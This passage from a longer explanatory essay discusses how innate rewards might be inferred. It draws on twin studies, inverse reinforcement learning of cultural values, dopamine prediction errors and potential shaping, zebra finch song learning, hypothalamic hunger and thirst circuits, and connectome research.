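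2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlation for a liking for sweets is 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins, the heritability is 40 percent. This assumes that both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings.

A reward that everyone shares doesn't affect this calculation. If every person's liking for sweets rose by ten points, both correlations would stay the same. Twin studies therefore can't show whether people have an innate reward for sweetness, only whether genes help to explain why some people like it more than others. Similarly, the heritability of having two eyes is close to zero because almost everyone has two and most exceptions come from injury or illness.

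High heritability doesn't show that a difference lies in innate reward either. Many people in East Asia inherit a form of an enzyme that lets a toxic product of alcohol build up, so drinking makes them flushed and sick, and they tend to drink less. They may have the same innate dislike of nausea as everyone else and have learned that drinking causes it, but an analyst might conclude that they inherited a weaker reward for alcohol.

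Wallace and colleagues applied the twin method to the ultimatum game in Sweden in 2007. They estimated that genetic differences explained more than 40 percent of the variation in which offers people rejected. These differences could affect anger, patience, concern for reputation or something else. The result is compatible with the large differences between societies, because a study of twins who grew up in one country can't measure how a different upbringing would change everyone's behavior.

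### Inferring a culture's rewards

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer cultural values. They recruited 300 US adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a cook who had to make as many onion soups as possible in a minute. A second cook had to walk much further for onions and repeatedly called for help. The participant could leave onions for this cook on a counter between the kitchens, but this took time. Participants didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

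In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White participants shared 0.14. This difference of 0.10 was smaller than the standard deviation within either group (0.28 and 0.21, respectively).

Oliveira and colleagues then searched for a reward function for each group, using hand-chosen features such as where the cook was and who had an onion. A program adjusted the rewards until an artificial agent that pursued them visited the same situations as the participants. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot was worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

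The fitted rewards capture some of what people value independently of the layout of one kitchen. In six new layouts, the agent with the Latino group's rewards still valued sharing more, relative to cooking, than the other agent did. It also donated more often in a simulated task after the researchers replaced onions with money in the reward function. But nobody tested whether the two groups of people would differ in that task, a test that Oliveira and colleagues call a necessary next step. As a caution, they cite the Maasai of East Africa, who play a trust game differently when the experimenter presents it as a local form of gift-giving.

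The rewards also depend on the list of features. People might enjoy the act of giving, want the other cook to have onions, or want the calls for help to stop. These motives lead to much the same behavior in this kitchen, as the grazer's and the bolter's rewards did beside the field. An experimenter could tell the first two motives apart by letting the other cook get onions from somewhere else. Someone who enjoys giving would keep leaving onions on the counter, while someone who only wants the other cook to have them could stop.

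Beliefs are another possible explanation, and Oliveira and colleagues didn't measure them. One participant may share because they expect the favor to be returned, and another may keep cooking because they didn't understand the call for help. In the second round, participants worked in the kitchen with the long walk, and a computer-controlled partner gave onions to half of them. Those who got help shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. This brief help may have changed what they valued, or only what they thought players of this game were supposed to do.

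The groups also differed in gender and political leaning as well as culture, with women making up 78 percent of the White group and 52 percent of the Latino group. Fitting one reward function to a whole group can produce a value that describes few of its members. If a quarter of a group shared generously and the rest never did, the fit would give the group a mild taste for sharing.

Even a perfect version of this study would reveal little about innate reward. If both groups were born with the same reward for helping, that reward would contribute to both fitted values, and the difference between 0.27 and 0.08 would come from something else. Neither value shows how much is innate, because everyone in the study had spent at least 18 years learning when to help.

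## Recording and stimulating the brain's reward circuits

The signal that neuroscientists know best, the reward prediction error, is identical in the grazer and the bolter, so recording it would not distinguish them. An electrode that could pick up reward itself might distinguish them where watching their behavior cannot, because the grazer's neurons would fire in the field and the bolter's would fire on the way out of the burrow.

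### Prediction errors in dopamine neurons

Some neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in brief bursts. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired when the light appeared instead. If the juice did not come, they briefly stopped firing at the moment it was due.

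This pattern matches the prediction error

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward and V the learned value. Unexpected juice gives a positive error, fully expected juice gives none, and missing juice leaves only the −V. Steinberg and colleagues tested the theory by stimulation in 2013. Rats that already know one cue for sugar water learn little about a second cue that appears alongside it, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue.

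*Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reviews evidence that the prediction error reflects what a reward is worth to the animal rather than its physical size, so the same juice is worth less after a delay. Mineault and colleagues therefore suggest inferring the reward function from measured errors, without full inverse reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for the error gives r = δ + V(current state) − γV(next state), but calculating r this way requires the values V as well as the errors δ.

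### Why the errors are the same

Potential shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward and lowers every state's value by Φ. The new prediction error is

δ′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(current) + γ[V(next) − Φ(next)] − [V(current) − Φ(current)]

Every Φ cancels, which leaves r + γV(next) − V(current), the original error. For a grazer and a bolter that have both learned the values of their best policy, the errors are:

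| Move | Grazer's prediction error | Bolter's prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the burrow | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = 0 |
| Stay in the burrow | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| Stay in the field | 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Return to the burrow | 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9 | −9 + 0.9 × 9 − 0 = −0.9 |

Conversely, if two reward functions give the same prediction error for every move, with the same discount factor, subtracting one error formula from the other shows that they differ by potential shaping. A perfect recording of prediction errors would therefore narrow the reward down to a family of functions related by potential shaping, but it could not identify which of them is the actual reward.

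Recorded prediction errors can still distinguish some reward functions that behavior cannot. If an animal finds a beetle half the time it digs, its digging looks the same whether it gets a reward of 2 for the beetle or 1 for digging. The errors differ, because the first animal has an error of +1 when it finds a beetle and −1 when it doesn't, while the second has no error either way. But the first pattern also fits an animal that gets no reward from the beetle itself and has learned that beetles lead to something worth 2. The recording therefore shows when an error occurs, but not whether it comes from reward or learned value.

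Recordings don't supply a unit of measurement either. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a review, describes an experiment in which each picture predicted either a smaller or a larger reward with equal probability. The larger reward produced the same dopamine response after every picture, even though it was ten times as big after some pictures as after others. The neurons had adjusted to the range of rewards each picture predicted. A stronger burst in one mouse than in another therefore need not mean that the first mouse values the reward more.

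### What would separate the two rewards

An experimenter could distinguish the grazer's reward function from the bolter's by measuring value separately, or by finding the inputs that carry reward to the dopamine neurons. If we silenced every neuron that carries value to the dopamine neurons, the remaining error would equal the reward, which for leaving the burrow is 0 in the grazer and 9 in the bolter. This works only if the silenced neurons carry all of the value and none of the reward. In 2016, Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons in mice, and found that many of them carried a mixture of reward and expectation.

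Choice tests can't determine the missing values, because an animal that picks the field over the burrow has to move there, and the shaped reward applies to that move too.

Recording from a newborn identifies its reward only if we know its initial values, the expectations it was born with. If the animal expects nothing, its first prediction error equals its reward. But Wiewiora's proof shows that inborn expectations can produce the same errors as a reward, so a pup whose dopamine neurons fire at its first taste of sugar may have either an innate reward for sugar or inborn expectations that cause the same response.

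Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that sweetness works as potential shaping. Animals need nutrition to survive, but digestion is too slow for them to learn from it which of their actions found the food. Taste provides an immediate estimate of the food's value, which the brain withdraws when the gut senses what the food contained. In Dayan's simulation, a morsel appeared on 30 percent of trials and the nutritional reward came several steps later. A learner with an accurate sense of taste discovered the value of the feeding place much faster than one without.

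Physiologists can test this by letting an animal lick one substance while a tube puts another into its stomach. Dayan concludes from such experiments that signals from the gut, which reach the dopamine system through the vagus nerve, largely determine how much an animal goes on to eat. If sweetness gave a fixed reward that nothing later canceled, animals would keep seeking sweet food without calories. A canceled reward and an inborn expectation are mathematically equivalent explanations, and the experiments can't distinguish them. Dayan favors the first on anatomical grounds, because the brain processes taste separately from the circuits that learn values.

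### How a finch judges its own song

A young male zebra finch practices his tutor's song for weeks without getting food for a good note, so his singing is a useful place to look for a reward that the brain generates internally.

In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues (2016) made adult finches hear apparent mistakes in their own singing by playing 50 milliseconds of song-like sound over some renditions of a chosen syllable. They recorded 125 neurons in the dopamine region of 26 birds, and 17 of the neurons responded. Their firing fell by an average of 75 percent after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, firing rose by 77 percent at about the time the distortion would have occurred. These neurons did not respond when a silent bird heard the same distorted song from a speaker, so the sound was not unpleasant in itself.

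Another test varied the bird's expectations by distorting one syllable 49 percent of the time and another 20 percent. If a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, the prediction error after a clean syllable equals the chance of distortion, 0.49 or 0.20. Firing rose roughly in proportion, by 67 and 22 percent. After a distorted syllable the errors should be −0.51 and −0.80, but firing fell by about the same amount for both, 59 and 63 percent. A reward function inferred from these neurons would probably be more accurate for rewards than for penalties.

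Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male birds from 61 to 100 days of age and measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the brain specialized for song. They tested whether each rendition of a syllable was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than the previous 11 had been. Dopamine rose after the closest tenth of renditions for 24 of 25 syllables, and fell after the furthest tenth for all 25. The dopamine response therefore depended on how the current rendition compared with recent ones, as a prediction error should. Over the next several hundred renditions, the song also tended to shift toward the variations that had come with more dopamine.

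This measure is somewhat circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever the bird has just sung, the adult song will resemble the renditions that got the most dopamine, even if the dopamine was unrelated to the tutor. Two other findings reduce this concern. Kasdin and colleagues saw more dopamine after renditions containing a newly acquired element of the tutor's syllable. Achiro, Shen and Bottjer (2017), in *Neural activity in cortico-basal ganglia circuits of juvenile songbirds encodes performance*, found neurons in another song area whose firing varied with similarity to the tutor's syllables.

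A young bird learns its melody, but it inherits something that makes it copy one. Young finches copy a tutor in the room but learn poorly from a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation*, a review of methods for measuring brain chemicals, recounts an experiment in which only a live tutor's singing triggered dopamine release in a song area called HVC. When the researchers combined artificial stimulation with song from a speaker, the birds copied that song. The bird may therefore inherit a rule about whose song to memorize, as well as a reward for matching the memory.

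*Correctness is its own reward* (Gong, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the second part might require. In the paper's model, as the tutor's song plays, a network learns to cancel it until the song produces almost no activity. When the bird later sings, any mismatch with the tutor's song leaves uncancelled activity, which serves as an error signal. A simple learning agent used this signal to copy real finch songs. Only a learning rule and some wiring are innate in the model, and neither specifies a melody.

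Some of the inputs to the songbird's dopamine region are known. Mandelblat-Cerf, Las and colleagues (2014), in *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning*, studied an auditory area that projects there. Its neurons responded to disrupted feedback only while the bird sang, and damage to the area impaired learning. This kind of input could help distinguish reward from value, although the area's neurons might combine the two.

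Researchers can also test directly which songs a young bird prefers to hear. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) let juveniles press one key that mostly played their father's song and another that mostly played a neighbor's. Early in learning, the juveniles preferred their father's song. But a bird may enjoy hearing a song without being rewarded for singing it, and the dopamine neurons that signaled how well adults sang did not respond to song played from a speaker.

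The reward for accurate singing also depends on what else the bird is doing. In Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023), *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, thirsty males that were alone showed strong dopamine responses to a water cue and to their own singing mistakes. Both responses shrank when a male sang to a female. Her calls during his song released dopamine in Area X, but playback of recorded calls did not reliably do so. Someone who recorded only solitary practice would overestimate how much a courting male cares about his mistakes.

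### Hunger, thirst and company

The hypothalamus offers a more direct route to innate reward, since it monitors the body's needs. One group of its neurons, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, becomes active when a mouse lacks food. In 2011, Aponte and colleagues gave these neurons a gene that let light switch them on. Well-fed mice began to eat within minutes of the light coming on.

In 2015, Betley and colleagues tested whether activity in neurons that drive hunger feels good or bad to a mouse. Mice came to avoid flavors and places paired with stimulating these neurons, and hungry mice came to prefer those paired with silencing them. Hunger therefore seems to work at least partly as a penalty that food removes. These results fit the drive-reduction theory but can't show whether the brain penalizes the need or rewards its reduction.

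These neurons become less active as soon as a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it eats. In 2017, Su, Alhadeff and Betley found that the drop lasts only if nutrients reach the gut. Dayan's theory would predict this if a food's appearance and taste provide a provisional estimate. The early drop also means that a recording of "hunger" partly reflects what the mouse expects.

Thirst works similarly. In 2017, Allen and colleagues stimulated neurons in the median preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus in mice, which made the mice drink and press a lever for water. The mice also learned to press a lever that only paused the stimulation.

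The need for company is harder to study, but researchers now have candidate circuits. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on hypothalamic circuits that control this need in mice. The laboratory found one group of neurons active during isolation and another active when mice meet again. In 2016, Matthews and colleagues studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a region of the brainstem. Stimulating these neurons made mice seek company more, but the mice avoided places where the stimulation occurred. Silencing them reduced the extra sociability that normally follows isolation. Loneliness may therefore act as a penalty too, at least in mice.

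### Sufficient, necessary and innate

If switching on a group of neurons produces a behavior, their activity is sufficient for it under those conditions. If silencing them abolishes the behavior, they are necessary for it. Neither result shows that the circuit is innate.

Learned behavior can pass tests of both necessity and sufficiency. In 2012, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues labeled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear a particular box. Reactivating these neurons with light made the mice freeze in a different box, although mice have no innate fear of either. In songbirds, dopamine is necessary for copying a tutor's song. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that juveniles copy poorly when dopamine in Area X is depleted. Kasdin and colleagues mention experiments in which activating dopamine release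 after high-pitched syllables made adults sing those syllables higher. The experimenters chose the direction of the change, so this sufficiency result shows that birds can learn from a dopamine signal, but not what they normally learn from it.

Whether neurons are necessary for a behavior can also depend on the animal's age when they are destroyed. In 2005, Luquet and colleagues destroyed AgRP neurons in mice. Adults stopped eating and starved, but mice that lost the neurons as newborns grew up eating nearly normally. An experimenter who tested only the newborns would have concluded that the neurons hardly mattered for feeding.

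The function of these neurons may even change with age. In 2019, Zimmer and colleagues found that AgRP neurons in ten-day-old pups responded to separation from the nest but not to a lack of milk. Stimulating them made isolated pups call more but did not make them drink more. The genome may program a switch from one need to another, or early feeding may help cause it, and we can't distinguish these possibilities from the adult experiments.

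The well-fed mice that ate under stimulation had been hungry before, so they had already had many chances to learn that food relieves hunger. Showing that a response is innate requires controlling the animal's experience. A good example is testing how rats respond to salt during their first sodium deficiency. Silencing neurons during such a test would show which ones the unlearned response depends on.

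### Cell atlases and wiring diagrams

An atlas of cell types makes these experiments possible by showing which genes distinguish one group of neurons from its neighbors. Researchers can use such a gene to make only those neurons sensitive to light. Atlases of the mouse brain published in 2023 list thousands of types to test, but most entries contain little information about what the cells do.

A wiring diagram can also show where a reward signal might come from. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Sugar normally activates one cluster of the dopamine neurons that send signals to the mushroom body, the fly's learning center. When researchers activate that cluster while the fly smells an odor, the fly later approaches that odor.

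Tracing the inputs to this cluster could help separate reward from learned value, which a recording of prediction errors doesn't do. A path from the taste organs that bypasses the mushroom body could carry reward, while a path back from the mushroom body could carry learned value. The wiring diagram doesn't show how connections change with experience, so researchers would still have to record from both paths before and after learning. A hardwired path could also carry an innate expectation instead of an innate reward.

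Mineault and colleagues propose using the same approach in mice to find which cortical areas send learned rewards to dopamine neurons. They also propose combining genetic studies with large surveys of behavior to learn how differences in the genome change what animals find rewarding. But they noted in 2024 that no complete wiring diagram existed for a mammal's brain and researchers had few tools for linking genes to wiring and wiring to function.

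### Other interpretations of the recordings

Inferring reward from dopamine assumes that dopamine signals a prediction error. Alexander and Gershman (2021), in *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, list several functions with no obvious connection to reward. Dopamine affects the perception of time, precedes movements, and reaches areas such as the hippocampus that aren't specialized for reward. They argue that dopamine does signal a prediction error, but that the brain also uses this error to learn how to divide the world into states. Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed a larger revision, in which dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning and the animal searches for what preceded a reward. If they are right, subtracting values from a dopamine signal would not give the reward.

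Birdsong further complicates the interpretation of dopamine signals. In *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, Xiao and Roberts (2026) found bursts of dopamine at the start of song sequences, which appeared as the birds learned. When they suppressed dopamine signaling at those moments in adults, the song gradually deteriorated. An analyst who interpreted every burst as a sign of reward might conclude that finches find it rewarding to begin singing.

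Some of this variety could help separate an animal's drives. In *Reward Bases*, a model of how animals learn about several needs, each kind of reward has its own value function and prediction error, and the body's current needs determine how heavily each value is weighted. Recording these signals separately could then reveal the individual drives, whereas behavior reflects only their weighted sum. The evidence so far is a reanalysis of a small set of recordings from one monkey.

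Researchers can also look beyond dopamine by training artificial networks on different objectives and testing which network's activity best matches neural recordings. Mineault and colleagues report that this has not identified the brain's objective. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, perhaps because any task that requires useful knowledge of language leads to similar internal activity. Mineault and colleagues also report that scores on a standard benchmark comparing vision models with the brain had barely risen in six years, and that minor changes in the scoring could change the models' ranking.

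Chalk, Tkačik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to the neurons themselves. Each neuron counts as an agent that chooses whether to fire, and the reward depends on the state of the network and its input. They tested the method on eight simulated neurons with a reward for firing exactly two spikes for one input and six for the other. Given enough data, it recovered this rule. The answer is unique because Chalk and colleagues assume a particular cost for making a neuron's firing depend on its inputs. Under that assumption, a network without outside input has a reward equal, up to scale and a constant, to

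Σ log [p(neuron's state | all other neurons) / p(neuron's state)]

where the sum is over neurons. This closely resembles the log-probability reward for behavior, and it too would return an answer where there is no purpose to find, such as in a network with random connections. Chalk and colleagues suggest testing an inferred reward by predicting how a network adapts when its inputs change or some of its cells die.

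### Whether to start with circuits or behavior

Byrnes argues that an adult's learned circuits are too complicated to decipher and that researchers should study the hypothalamus and brainstem directly. Doing so might reveal a drive that nobody has thought to look for. For example, researchers would not have guessed from adult feeding that the neurons involved also respond to separation from the nest in pups.

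In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues argued instead that detailed study of behavior has to come first, because a circuit's function is hard to recognize without knowing what the animal is trying to do. The same year, Jonas and Kording illustrated the problem with a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. When they removed transistors one at a time, some proved necessary for only one game. No transistor is specifically for Donkey Kong, but a researcher who didn't know how computers work could easily have concluded that some were.

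The successful cases favor starting with behavior. Researchers knew about hunger, thirst and song copying long before they found the neurons, so they knew what to withhold, distort or stimulate. They then studied the circuits to answer questions that behavior had left open, such as whether hunger works partly as a penalty. For a drive such as the desire for approval, they have neither a deficit to induce nor an agreed behavior to measure, and they can't tell from a list of cell types which neurons to try first. It may be better to start with a specific proposal about what the circuit detects, such as another person's attention, that makes different predictions for an inexperienced infant and for an adult.
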